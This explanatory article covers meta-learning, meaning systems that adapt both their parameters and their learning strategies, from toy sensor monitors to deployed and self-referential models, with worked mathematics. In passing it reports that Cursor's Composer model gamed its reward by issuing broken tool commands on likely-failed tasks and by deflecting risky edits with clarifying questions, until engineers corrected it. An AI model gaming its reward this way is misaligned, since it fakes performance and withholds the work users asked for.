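# How deployed AI systems adapt both their task parameters and their learning strategies

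## What changes when a system learns how to learn

Meta-learning, also called learning to learn, is the part of machine learning in which a system improves how it learns as well as what it knows. In ordinary machine learning, engineers choose a model, some data and a procedure for adjusting the model, and the procedure stays fixed. A meta-learning system adjusts the procedure too. If it makes a bad adjustment in a laboratory, researchers have to rerun the experiment, but a bad adjustment can do more harm in a system that people already rely on, because a change to the procedure affects every later change the system makes to itself.

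Jürgen Schmidhuber used the phrase "learning how to learn" in the title of his 1987 diploma thesis, which proposed that an evolutionary search could improve its own search methods. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt called their 1998 collection *Learning to Learn*.

### A sensor monitor with two things to learn

An office building might have a few hundred temperature sensors and a program that looks for faulty ones. (*Human-Inspired Continuous Learning of Internal Reasoning Processes* (Su, 2026) simulates a related task.) The program compares each sensor's reading with those of nearby sensors and flags the sensor when the gap exceeds a threshold, say 3 °C. A technician then inspects the flagged sensor and records whether it had failed. Routine inspections find the faults the program missed.

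The threshold is a *task parameter*, a value that determines how the system performs its task. In a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text), the task parameters are billions of numerical weights and any standing instructions placed before the user's request.

The monitor also has a rule that raises the threshold by half a degree after a false alarm and lowers it by half a degree after a missed fault. That rule is its *learning strategy*. A learning strategy is whatever determines how task parameters change, such as the starting point, the size of each step, the update rule, the choice of data, the procedure for storing memories, or the code that proposes improvements.

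One more piece of the system is *hand-written logic*, which runs exactly as people wrote it and does not learn. When a sensor has stayed flagged for ten minutes, a few lines of code sound an alarm and call the technician. A model trained on past call-outs could do the same job, as could code that a language model generated for the purpose. Either would be a *learned procedure*.

The *inner loop* adjusts the threshold from experience, and how well it works depends on the step size. Suppose the heating comes on in October and the right threshold rises from 3 °C to 5 °C. The monitor reaches it after four false alarms if each step is half a degree, but needs forty if each step is a twentieth of a degree. With the larger step, however, a single wrong entry by the technician shifts the threshold by half a degree. The better step size depends on how often conditions change and how often technicians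 make mistakes, and both may be unknown in advance.

The *outer loop* changes the learning strategy according to how well the inner loop did. It might run the monitor with several step sizes across many buildings and keep the one that led to the fewest mistakes. Huisman (2024), in *Understanding deep meta-learning*, writes the aim, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)} \left[ L_T\big(g_\omega(T)\big) \right]$$

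In the formula, T is one task, in this case one building. The strategy is ω, and g_ω(T) is the set of task parameters that the inner loop learns for T using that strategy. L_T measures the errors the system then makes, 𝔼 averages them over the range of buildings, and the outer loop searches for the ω with the lowest average. A strategy can therefore be scored only after the inner loop has finished learning with it. Where every step is smooth enough for calculus, the outer loop can compute the *meta-gradient*, the derivative of later performance with respect to the strategy, and use it to adjust ω. Rewritten code has no such derivative, so in that case the outer loop has to try versions and compare them.

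### Learning the strategy before release, or in use

In the usual research set-up, as Huisman describes it, the outer loop runs on one set of tasks and then stops. When researchers evaluate the model on new tasks, it still updates its task parameters, but its learning strategy stays fixed. A manufacturer could build the monitor that way by choosing the step size on fifty trial buildings and locking it before the first sale. Each customer's threshold would keep changing, but by a rule the manufacturer had tested, and the test results would remain valid as long as customers' buildings resembled the trial ones.

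An outer loop that keeps running after release gets data from one building instead of fifty, and any bad settings it tries affect the people in that building. It is also slow. Last week's readings may be enough to judge a new threshold, but a new step size can be judged only after the monitor has used it to learn through several changes of conditions, which could take a year.

A fixed learning strategy can go out of date. The position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. The tasks may drift away from the ones the designers had in mind, or the system may become so capable that the old way of teaching it stops working. One of the paper's examples is Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager chooses its next task and stores each new skill as a small program, but it always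 acquires skills in the same way. Liu and van der Schaar expect agents that manage more of their own learning to make more sustained progress, though they concede that the claim still needs systematic study.

### Four cases

Systems differ in how much of this machinery can move once they are in use.

| Case | What can change in use | The sensor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing adapts | Nothing, until people install a new version | The threshold stays at 3 °C |
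| 2. Only task parameters adapt | Task parameters, by a strategy that people set | The threshold moves in half-degree steps |
| 3. A fixed outer loop adapts the strategy | Task parameters and the learning strategy | A program that people wrote compares step sizes and picks one |
| 4. The system can change the outer loop too | All of the above, and the process that changes the strategy | The monitor can rewrite the program that compares step sizes |

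In its most extreme form, the fourth case is a *self-referential system*, which can change its own learning strategy with no separate, fixed level making the changes.

Most deployed language-model agents (systems that use a language model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) appear to belong to the first case. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without further training the weights. In the survey, 79% wrote the model's instructions by hand, with or without a language model's help, and only 9% used software that optimises the instructions automatically. This evidence is indirect, because the questions concerned how teams build agents, and an agent with frozen weights may still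 accumulate memories. The data also stop in November 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates of prevalence.

Providers of language models usually save up their changes and make them centrally, on a cycle that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts at weeks to months. The way models are tested may partly explain this. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is the loss of certification, and that computing time matters less. The benchmark report, the review by people who tried to make the model misbehave, and any external sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, none of those documents describes the model any longer.

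Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its model much faster than that. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company turns users' reactions to its Composer model into a reward signal, adjusts the model's weights accordingly, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer is a deployed example of the second case, because people still control the learning strategy. For example, Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Engineers outside the training loop fixed this by changing the reward rule so that broken commands counted against the model.

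In a research design from Google, a language model would move what it learned in use into its long-term weights during scheduled "sleep" phases. The design has not shipped, and as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out, people still define the training rules. It may therefore also belong to the second case, although it is popularly described as a model that makes itself smarter.

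The clearest deployed example of the third case runs at YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two levels. At the lower level, a video-ranking model trains its weights against a reward that stands in for viewers' satisfaction. At the upper level, language-model agents propose changes to the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the network's structure and the reward itself, then choose which proposals to test on live traffic. One proposal, which replaced the optimiser and its settings, raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.06% in live tests with real users (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.09%). The gain is small, and Google's own staff measured it. People built both levels, supply the first research idea and review the final figures. *RecEvolve* (2026) reports a similar arrangement on another large production recommender,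 where people observe and contribute new ideas.

There is little evidence of the fourth case in deployment, though agents that edit their own improvement code exist in experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them studied improvement judged by a fixed outside evaluator, with people auditing the outcome. It adds that outsiders learn about practice inside the leading AI companies only from what those companies publish, so the absence of reports proves little.

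*RecHarness* (2026) describes AgentX, a system for improving recommenders whose loop also updates the agents that make the improvements. If the stages of the loop stay fixed while the agents change, AgentX falls between the third case and the fourth. *DualEvolve* (Gao, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests a comparable design on public datasets. Its agents rewrite a recommender's model and training code, while another process scores how well the agents ran their experiments and revises the rules they follow. An extra level like this makes more of the system adjustable, though people still designed the top level.

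The same distinction applies to news of models that rewrite themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a test, not yet peer reviewed, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them without a training run. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Unlike in ordinary training, the model devised the edit itself. But each session started from the original weights, so no edit changed the model that made the next one.

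### Replacing one version with another

In every case where something changes, a person or a system has to choose between the *incumbent*, the version now in use, and the *candidate*, its proposed replacement. An *acceptance test* is the rule for deciding, from evidence, whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. For the sensor monitor, the operator might replay a year of records with both step sizes and accept the new one only if it misses no more faults than the old one and raises fewer false alarms. Cursor runs each new Composer through a set of evaluations and releases it if they show no significant regressions.

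YouTube's process has more stages. A candidate first needs a good score on recorded data, then a trial on live traffic, then a person's review. Wang and colleagues also set limits, such as a 1% cap on the rise in one protected metric. They put that cap in the instructions for the agent that ranks the candidates. A language model may not follow an instruction, so the later human review matters.

Some bad candidates pass the tests, so operators keep two remedies. A *fallback* is a trusted procedure that can take over while the system is running. For example, if the learned alarm model returns nothing within a second, the system uses the old ten-minute rule instead. A *rollback* restores an earlier version after a change has been deployed.

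Rollback gets harder the more a system can change. Chen and colleagues order the changes that deployed systems make by how long they last. A revised answer lasts for one episode and a temporary weight update lasts for a session, but changes to stored skills and surrounding code accumulate indefinitely. Suppose the monitor has run with a bad step size for a month. Restoring the old step size does not restore the old threshold, so the operator needs a copy of both saved at the same moment. Even then, the faults that the monitor missed during that month remain undetected.

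### Two meanings of stability

Su wants a system to replace its own learning methods while "maintaining operational stability", and leaves the phrase undefined. A usable definition of *operational stability* has four parts, each of them about the running system:

- Its internal values stay bounded. The threshold cannot drift to 40 °C, and the step size cannot keep doubling.
- Its performance stays within a stated tolerance, for example at most two missed faults in a hundred.
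- It satisfies its constraints, such as calling the technician within ten minutes.
- People can restore it after a bad change.

A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A threshold stuck at 9 °C, for example, is bounded but nearly useless. In a real case, Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. If left alone, this habit sharply reduces the rate of editing, with no crash or runaway number to reveal the problem. Cursor's staff noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

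Learning theory has a different notion with a similar name, *algorithmic stability*, which concerns how much a learning algorithm's output changes when its training data changes slightly. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this kind of analysis in 2002, and Maurer extended it to meta-learning in 2005. In *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning*, Wang and Arora consider replacing one whole training task and also one example from the new task. They call the algorithm stable to degree β if its loss on any data point then changes by at most β. In one of the simpler settings they analyse, they prove a bound on β that shrinks in proportion to 1/m + 1/n, where m is the number of training tasks and n is the number of examples in each. A small β means that good results on the training tasks are a reliable guide to results on new ones.

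Neither property guarantees the other. A monitor that ignores its data and keeps its threshold at 9 °C has perfect algorithmic stability, because no change in the data can affect it, but it may miss most faults. Another monitor's step size might depend largely on one unusual building, yet the monitor could still run for years within its limits if those limits are hard and the operator can restore last week's version. Wang and Arora's theorems also assume that the training tasks and the new tasks come at random from one unchanging range. This isn't guaranteed for a monitor in use, because the heating comes on, people replace sensors, and the monitor's own alarms affect which sensors the technician inspects.

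## The mathematics of updating a model and its learning strategy together

When the inner and outer loops are both smooth enough for calculus, two equations describe them:

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, D_t; \varphi)$$

$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \beta \, \frac{d L_{\text{val}}(w_K)}{d\varphi}$$

The task parameters are w, and the learning strategy is φ, which Huisman writes as ω. The update rule U takes the current w and some data D_t and returns the next w. After K steps, the outer loop measures the loss L_val on data that the inner loop has not used. It then moves φ against the meta-gradient, with step size β. The outer loop needs separate data because otherwise a strategy that only helped the system memorise its examples would score well. The evidence on how the two equations behave together comes from proofs and benchmark tests, not from deployed systems.

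Because φ influences all K steps, the outer loop has to accumulate its effect step by step:

$$\frac{dw_{t+1}}{d\varphi} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial w}\,\frac{dw_t}{d\varphi} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial \varphi}$$

The last term is the direct effect of φ on the current step, and the term before it carries forward the effect of φ on earlier steps.

*Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (Zhang, Li and Giannakis, 2025) starts from an ideal version of the problem, in which the inner loop finds the best possible w for each task before the outer loop evaluates φ. This is generally infeasible for a neural network, so practical methods run a small number of steps, commonly one or five, and evaluate the resulting w.

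### Learning where to start

In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, φ is the starting point of the inner loop. Each task begins at w₀ = φ and takes K ordinary gradient steps of a fixed size α. With one step, the meta-gradient is

$$(I - \alpha H)\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(w_1)$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the training loss curves at φ. If the starting point shifts slightly, the end point shifts by I − αH times as much.

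*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2022) compares MAML with ordinary training, which chooses w to minimize the average loss before any adaptation. The main setting is linear regression with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. A hard task has a shallow loss, so gradient descent makes slow progress.

Suppose the easy task has curvature 1 and its best w is 0, while the hard task has curvature 0.2 and its best w is 10. Each task gets one step of size 1, with plenty of data. By their formulas, ordinary training gives a starting w of 1.67, near the easy task's solution. One step from there solves the easy task but only cuts the hard task's distance from w = 10 from 8.33 to 6.67. MAML gives a starting w of 10, which already solves the hard task, and one step still solves the easy task.

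Such an example uses numbers chosen to favour MAML. Collins and colleagues prove that MAML gains substantially only if some tasks are much harder than others and the hard tasks' solutions lie close together, far from those of the easy tasks. In other cases, ordinary training may do nearly as well with less computation.

 

### A step size that adjusts itself

The simplest outer loop to work by hand adjusts a single step size α. Write g_t for the gradient of the loss at w_t, so that the inner loop is w_{t+1} = w_t − αg_t. If α grows slightly, w_{t+1} moves a little further along −g_t. The loss at the new point therefore changes at the rate

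$$\frac{dL(w_{t+1})}{d\alpha} = -\,g_{t+1}\cdot g_t$$

The outer loop moves α the opposite way:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \beta\, g_{t+1}\cdot g_t$$

If two successive gradients point in the same direction, the last step was too short and α rises. If they point in opposite directions, the step overshot and α falls.

The loss ½(w − 10)² has gradient w − 10. If w starts at 0 and α at 0.1, the first step moves w to 1. The gradients at w = 0 and w = 1 are −10 and −9, and their product is 90. With β = 0.001, α rises by 0.09, to 0.19. With β = 0.03, it rises by 2.7, to 2.8.

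| Step | α used (β = 0.001) | w after the step | α used (β = 0.03) | w after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 4.57 | −1.57 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 6.18 | 18.7 | −728 |

On this loss, each step multiplies the error by 1 − α, so the error shrinks only while α is between 0 and 2. The small β speeds up learning, with w reaching 6.18 after four steps, compared with 3.44 when α is fixed at 0.1. The large β pushes α outside that range, and the error grows from 9 to 16.2, then to about 42 and about 738.

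With α fixed at 0.1, the inner loop is stable, and an engineer who tested it alone would have approved it, but the outer loop destabilised it in one update. Setting β to 0.001 is safe when the target is 10, but if the target were 100, the first product would be 9,000 and α would jump to 9.1.

Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, study a version that divides the product by the squared length of g_t, which removes this dependence on scale. On a toy quadratic problem, the loss still spiked as high as 10³⁰ before it fell, and they note that most users would have stopped the program long before it converged. They prove that, for smooth convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and step sizes confined to a bounded set, the spike occurs in a warm-up phase while the outer loop is still learning a good step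 size, and that fast convergence follows.

Their remedy is a *null step*, in which the inner loop keeps the old w whenever the new one would not reduce the loss. This requires one extra evaluation of the loss per step. The outer loop continues to adjust α during null steps.

A null step leaves w unchanged but does not keep α stable. In the example with β = 0.03 and no division by the gradient's length, w would stay at 1 while α went from 2.8 to −1.57, then 4.68, then −4.26, swinging wider each time. The loss would not rise, but the system would never learn. Dividing by the squared gradient fixes this case because α then settles towards 1, the step size that takes w to the target in one update. Adjusting the logarithm of α would prevent negative values, but not values that are too large.

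### Separate step sizes for separate weights

A single step size α works poorly if some task parameters should stay fixed while others should keep changing. In *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, Sutton (1992) gave each input of a linear model its own step size and derived an outer loop, Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), to update them all. He intended it for tasks that change over time.

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) shows the benefit of this on a problem with two weights. The correct value of one weight is always 0, while that of the other is 1 or −1 and flips with probability one half every 20 steps. The best step sizes are 0 for the constant weight and about 0.33 for the flipping one. IDBD moved towards that pair from every starting point plotted. RMSProp, a widely used optimiser, did not, and from two of its three starting points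 it ended further away than it began. RMSProp scales steps by the recent size of the gradients, and here both weights had gradients of similar size.

In another of their tests, a single target drifts at a speed that changes every 50,000 steps, under constant measurement noise. The best step size, α, can be calculated exactly. It is about 0.10 when the standard deviation of the drift per step is a tenth of the noise's, and about 0.62 when the two are equal. IDBD tracked this value closely. RMSProp adjusted its step size in the wrong direction, because faster drift makes the errors larger and RMSProp responds to larger errors with smaller steps. These are linear toy problems, and Degris and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches for neural networks.

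Meta-SGD, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2017, jointly learns a starting value and a step size for every weight. Learning the step sizes as well has brought modest and uneven gains. Zhang and colleagues tabulate image-recognition scores for models that see one example of each of five classes. On the miniImageNet dataset, Meta-SGD scores 50.5% and MAML scores 48.7%. On the larger tieredImageNet, Meta-SGD scores 50.9% and MAML scores 51.7%. The error margins overlap in both cases.

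### Clusters of tasks, and what "hierarchical" means

One starting point may also suit a mixed set of tasks badly. A warehouse and a hospital probably need different initial thresholds, but learning each building's from scratch wastes what similar buildings have in common. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchically Structured Meta-learning*, take a middle course. Their method, HSML, first condenses a task's training examples into a short list of numbers. It then assigns the task to several clusters at once, with larger shares for nearer clusters, and repeats this through layers of four, two and one clusters. From the result it computes a gate, a multiplier for each entry of the shared starting point:

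$$w_0 = \varphi \circ o_i$$

Here o_i is the gate for task i, and ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. In the published algorithm, only the starting point varies by cluster. The inner step size is the same for every task, although a similar gate could in principle set that too.

HSML averaged 49.4% accuracy on a mixture of bird, texture, aircraft and fungus images with one example per class, against 44.8% for MAML and 45.7% for Meta-SGD. On miniImageNet, where the tasks have no obvious groups, Yao and colleagues report only comparable results. HSML can also add clusters during training if the average loss over a block of tasks exceeds a set multiple of the previous block's average.

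Other researchers use "hierarchical" for different arrangements. Devos and Dandi (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Learning to Meta-Learn*, add a third level of learning above MAML. Their starting point adapts first to a family of tasks, using a few tasks from that family, and then to one task within it, as if the monitor adapted to a city and then to a building. The exact gradient at the top level involves third derivatives, so they approximate it. In Zou and Feng's *Hierarchical Meta Learning* (2019), the levels are tasks with different output structures, such as sorting images into two, three or five categories, not further loops of learning. The aim is a starting point that works when the number of categories changes. The term "hierarchical meta-learning" in a product description therefore doesn't establish how many levels of the system can change.

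### What long inner loops do to the meta-gradient

A longer inner loop gives a fairer test of φ because it shows more of the strategy's effect on w. However, the computation grows in proportion to K, and the standard method of differentiating also stores the intermediate steps. If the loop stops early, the error in the meta-gradient can grow in proportion to the distance between w_K and the fully trained w, according to Zhang and colleagues. First-order versions of MAML reduce computation in a different way, by treating I − αH as I, which ignores the curvature.

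The step-size rule derived above is an extreme case of truncation because it includes only the effect of α on the very next loss. For example, suppose the loss is ½(x² + 0.1y²), which is steep in x and shallow in y, and both start at 10. The fixed α that gives the lowest loss after one step is about 1.01, which almost eliminates x but leaves 90% of y. The fixed α that gives the lowest loss after ten steps is about 1.65, which makes x overshoot zero repeatedly but shrinks y faster. After ten steps, the loss is 0.60 with α = 1.01 and 0.14 with α = 1.65. An outer loop that evaluates strategies over a short period will tend to select those that reduce the loss quickly, even if others would reduce it more over time.

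Long inner loops can also make the meta-gradient explode. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a small change in w₀ by 1 − αH. At α = 2.8 and curvature 1, that factor is −1.8, so ten steps magnify the change 357 times. Neural network losses curve downwards in places, and there the factor can exceed 1 for any positive α.

Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on how abruptly the meta-gradient can change as φ moves. For ordinary gradient descent it contains the term

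$$(1 + \alpha G)^{2K}$$

where G limits the curvature of the task loss. If αG is 0.1, this term is 2.6 for five steps and about 190 million for a hundred. It describes the worst case, but their outer step size has to shrink in inverse proportion to the whole bound.

This is one reason engineers usually make the outer loop slower than the inner. Another is that if φ changes before w has settled, the measured loss depends on both the old and new strategies, and the outer loop may attribute the result to the wrong one. Slower updates also average over more tasks, so one odd building has less influence. However, a slow outer loop takes longer to undo its mistakes.

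### What the theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed outer loop, the number of outer steps needed to bring the meta-gradient below ε grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many steps. They assume that the gradients and Hessians of the task losses change at bounded rates, that the differences between tasks are bounded, and that the outer loop keeps sampling from the same collection of tasks. They do not assume convex losses, which makes the theorem more relevant to neural networks than Chu and colleagues' analysis.

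A small meta-gradient means only that small changes to φ no longer help much, so the system may still perform badly. The theorem also requires a small inner-loop step size. α must be below (2^{1/K} − 1)/G, which is about 0.15/G for five steps and 0.007/G for a hundred, although gradient descent on a simple quadratic stays stable up to 2/G. In the worked example, where G is 1, even the α of 0.19 that worked well would be too large for the theorem to cover a five-step inner loop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that constants such as G are hard to estimate for large networks, and that in practice people find workable values by trying a range of them. Doing this in a deployed system exposes its users to some bad values.

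Wang and Arora's algorithmic stability result for performance on new tasks requires an outer step size of at most 1/(λT) when the inner loop uses gradient descent and the losses are smooth and convex. Here T is the number of outer updates, and λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps each task's w near the shared starting point. For example, if λ and the upper limit on the losses' curvature are both 1 and T is 1,000, the inner step size can be as large as 0.67, but the outer step size can be at most 0.001.

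At that speed, each update moves the starting point at most one thousandth of the way towards the average of the tasks' solutions. If that average did not change, all thousand updates together would cover about 63% of the distance. The theorem thus achieves stability by limiting how far the strategy can move in total. The formula cannot be applied to a monitor that has to run indefinitely, because such a monitor has no fixed T.

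### When the environment keeps changing

*On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Continual Meta-Learning* (Chen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) drops the assumption that the range of tasks never changes. It divides time into N periods of M tasks each, and the range may shift only between periods. Here φ holds a starting point and an inner step size. When the outer loop detects a shift, it takes one large step, then smaller steps that shrink as 1/√k, where k counts the tasks since the shift. The large step lets φ adapt to the new range when continually shrinking steps would have become too small, and the smaller steps then let it settle.

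For gradient descent in the inner loop, they bound the average excess loss, meaning the gap between the w that the system learns and the best w for each task. The bound is of the order of

$$\left(\bar V + \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M\sqrt{N}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

V̄ is the typical spread of the tasks' solutions within a period, P is the total distance the best strategy moves from period to period, and m is the number of examples per task. Excess loss falls with more tasks per period and rises with larger shifts. Chen and colleagues conclude that a small excess loss is impossible if environments differ greatly and change often. The proof still requires convex, smooth losses and random sampling within each task.

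The experiments compared the algorithm with several others on image benchmarks, including MAML with its starting point frozen. On a mixture of handwritten characters, digits and clothing, the adaptive algorithm averaged 86.9% accuracy and frozen MAML 83.8%. The adaptive algorithm did 11 points better on the unfamiliar digits but two points worse on the characters it had originally trained on. On a harder dataset of printed symbols, it beat frozen MAML by only 0.7 points. CMAML, an earlier method that also keeps updating its starting point, scored 61.9% there, nearly 15 points below frozen MAML, so continuing to run the outer loop can evidently do more harm than stopping it.

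The version that scored best assumed a shift at regular intervals instead of detecting shifts. The experimenters set the interval from the true probability of a shift. An operator would have to guess the interval or search for it.

The benchmarks also supply a correct label for every test example, whereas the monitor gets labels mainly for the sensors it flags. If its threshold drifts too high, it flags fewer sensors and the records show fewer false alarms, but many of the extra missed faults go unrecorded until a routine inspection. An outer loop that minimised recorded errors could therefore favour strategies that push the threshold up, even with an accurate meta-gradient, because that gradient would be of recorded errors rather than actual errors.

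Even with perfect labels, one building may produce too few tasks. Suppose the monitor has to relearn its threshold twice a year and the building changes character every two years. M is then 4, and the term 1/√M is 0.5. If a hundred similar buildings going through the same changes shared one outer loop, M would be 400 and the term would be 0.05. The bound omits constants, so only the ratio between these values is meaningful. That tenfold reduction gives a manufacturer a strong reason to run the outer loop centrally, although a bad change to φ would then reach all hundred buildings at once.

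## The mathematics of systems that change their own update rule

An outer loop that adjusts a step size needs a step size of its own, β, and people have to choose it well. An engineer could add a third loop to learn β, but that loop would also need a step size, and so would any loop added above it. However tall the tower gets, people set the top level:

$$w \leftarrow U_0(w;\varphi_1), \quad \varphi_1 \leftarrow U_1(\varphi_1;\varphi_2), \quad \dots, \quad \varphi_{n-1} \leftarrow U_{n-1}(\varphi_{n-1};\varphi_n)$$

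Here φ₁ is the learning strategy, φ₂ determines how φ₁ changes, and φₙ never changes.

*Dynamic Nested Hierarchies* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a network that adds and removes its own levels of learning and adjusts how often each level updates. An extra level makes those decisions by minimising a loss, but people still choose the loss, the step sizes and the threshold for adding a level.

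A self-referential system avoids the tower by keeping its task parameters and its learning strategy in a single object, W:

$$W_{t+1} = F(W_t, x_t)$$

W determines both how the system responds to the input x_t and how W itself changes, so the system can revise everything it has learned. The formula F stays fixed, much as a program that rewrites its own source code still needs an interpreter to run it. Here too, the evidence comes from proofs and benchmark tests.

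### A matrix that edits itself

Schmidhuber proposed a neural network of this kind in 1993. Special input and output units let it look up any one of its own weights by number, read it and change it. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) revived the idea with an update that changes the whole weight matrix at once.

They started from a pair of networks in which one, the programmer, rewrites the other's weights as data arrive. The programmer's own weights stay fixed after training. In earlier work they had put a second programmer above the first, but they point out that such a hierarchy has no end, because the highest programmer is always fixed. They therefore merged the levels into one matrix W. For each input x, it produces four outputs:

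$$(y, k, q, b) = W s(x)$$

The layer passes y on as its answer. The key k selects what to change in W, the query q selects what to change it to, and b sets the step size. The function s rescales a list of numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. W then updates itself:

$$\bar v = W s(k), \qquad v = W s(q), \qquad W \leftarrow W + \sigma(b)\,(v - \bar v)\,s(k)^\top$$

W currently returns v̄ for the key, and the update moves that output towards the target v. The function σ keeps the step size between 0 and 1. Because v has one entry for every row of W, the update changes the rows that produce k, q and b as well as those that produce y. W will therefore compute its update for the next input by a slightly different rule.

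Gradient descent sets only the initial values of W, before the system is used. After that, no term in the formulas measures error. W generates its own targets, and correct labels affect it only if they are part of the input. Irie and colleagues acknowledge there is no guarantee that the self-modifications will continue to serve the objective W was trained on.

In tests, the self-referential matrix matched a fixed programmer on single tasks and did somewhat better when tasks changed. On miniImageNet with one example per class, both scored 47.0%, 1.7 points below MAML. In another test, both models saw handwritten characters and then, without warning, photographs, with each correct label arriving one step late. The matrix averaged 53.3% on the photographs, compared with 50.4% for the fixed programmer.

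They also trained agents on six video games together. On unseen levels, the self-referential agent had a normalised score of 20.0, compared with 18.6 for the fixed programmer and 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. The standard deviations were just under 2, so self-modification clearly helped, but the advantage over the fixed programmer may be due to chance. Resetting the matrix every 50 steps lowered the score to 16.1, removing most of the benefit. The agent could vary its step sizes but apparently did so little, as they stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 throughout.

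### Nested Learning and HOPE

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. A Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has only the fastest and the slowest. Its attention mechanism responds afresh to every token (a word or part of a word), while its weights, including the matrices that turn each token into a key, a value and a query, stop changing when training ends. Keys label stored information, values are the information, and queries are used to look it up.

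Their HOPE model has two components meant to fill the gap. In the self-modifying component, small networks called memories replace the fixed key and value matrices and keep changing as the model reads. Other memories set the step size and how much old content to keep. Each memory generates its own training target, as W does in the self-referential matrix. The output then passes through a *continuum memory system*, a chain of ordinary network blocks that update at different intervals. Blocks with shorter intervals adapt quickly, and those with longer intervals retain information for longer.

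The comparison below includes Titans, an earlier model whose memory updates during use.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 17.9 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| Average accuracy on eight language and common-sense tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Extracting facts from web pages | 71.4% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| Finding the right entry among several in 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

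Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. HOPE predicted text better than either alternative, but it was much worse than the Transformer at retrieving exact details from a long passage. A Transformer keeps every earlier token available, whereas HOPE compresses them into memories of limited size. The models in the first two rows have 1.3 billion weights, which is small for a language model, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

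HOPE differs from Titans in both components, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of self-modification. Behrouz and colleagues tested this by removing one feature at a time. The full model had a perplexity of 12.2 and an average accuracy of 58.1%. Keeping the map that produces values fixed after training raised perplexity to 13.9 and lowered accuracy to 55.1%. Doing the same to the map that produces keys gave 13.8 and 56.9%. Removing the continuum memory system had a smaller effect, giving 13.0 and 57.3%. These results have no error margins, but they suggest that self-modification helps the model predict text.

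HOPE's results on continual learning are weaker evidence for self-modification, because the models tested did not include the self-modifying component. The researchers instead added the continuum memory system to existing Llama models and kept ordinary attention. In one test, a model learned two unfamiliar languages in sequence and then had to translate both. With three extra levels of memory, it recovered nearly all the ability that an ordinary model showed when it learned each language separately. The researchers also say that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited capacity must discard some information to store more.

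Much of HOPE stays fixed after training. People choose the update formula, the number of levels and how often each level updates. Outer training uses meta-gradients to set the starting state of each memory, and new contexts begin from that state. The paper is inconsistent about the map that produces queries. The text describes it as the only map that does not adapt, but the update equation and the removal test both include it among the memories that do. Keeping it fixed made little difference and gave a perplexity of 12.2 and an accuracy of 57.4%.

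### VisionHOPE's five memories

*VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies HOPE's self-modifying component to images. The researchers found that the original update was unstable on images and derived a limit on its step size. Their model divides an image into patches, for example in a 14 by 14 grid, and represents each patch as a list of numbers, x. It reads the patches in order and updates five memories as it goes.

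| Memory | What it produces | What that controls |
|---|---|---|
| Content, Mᵐ | y = Mᵐq | The output for the patch, given a query q |
| Key, Mᵏ | k = Mᵏx | Where the memories change |
| Value, Mᵛ | v = Mᵛx | The targets for the change |
| Learning rate, m^η | η, from m^η x | The size of the step |
| Retention, m^ρ | ρ, from m^ρ x | The share of old content that remains |

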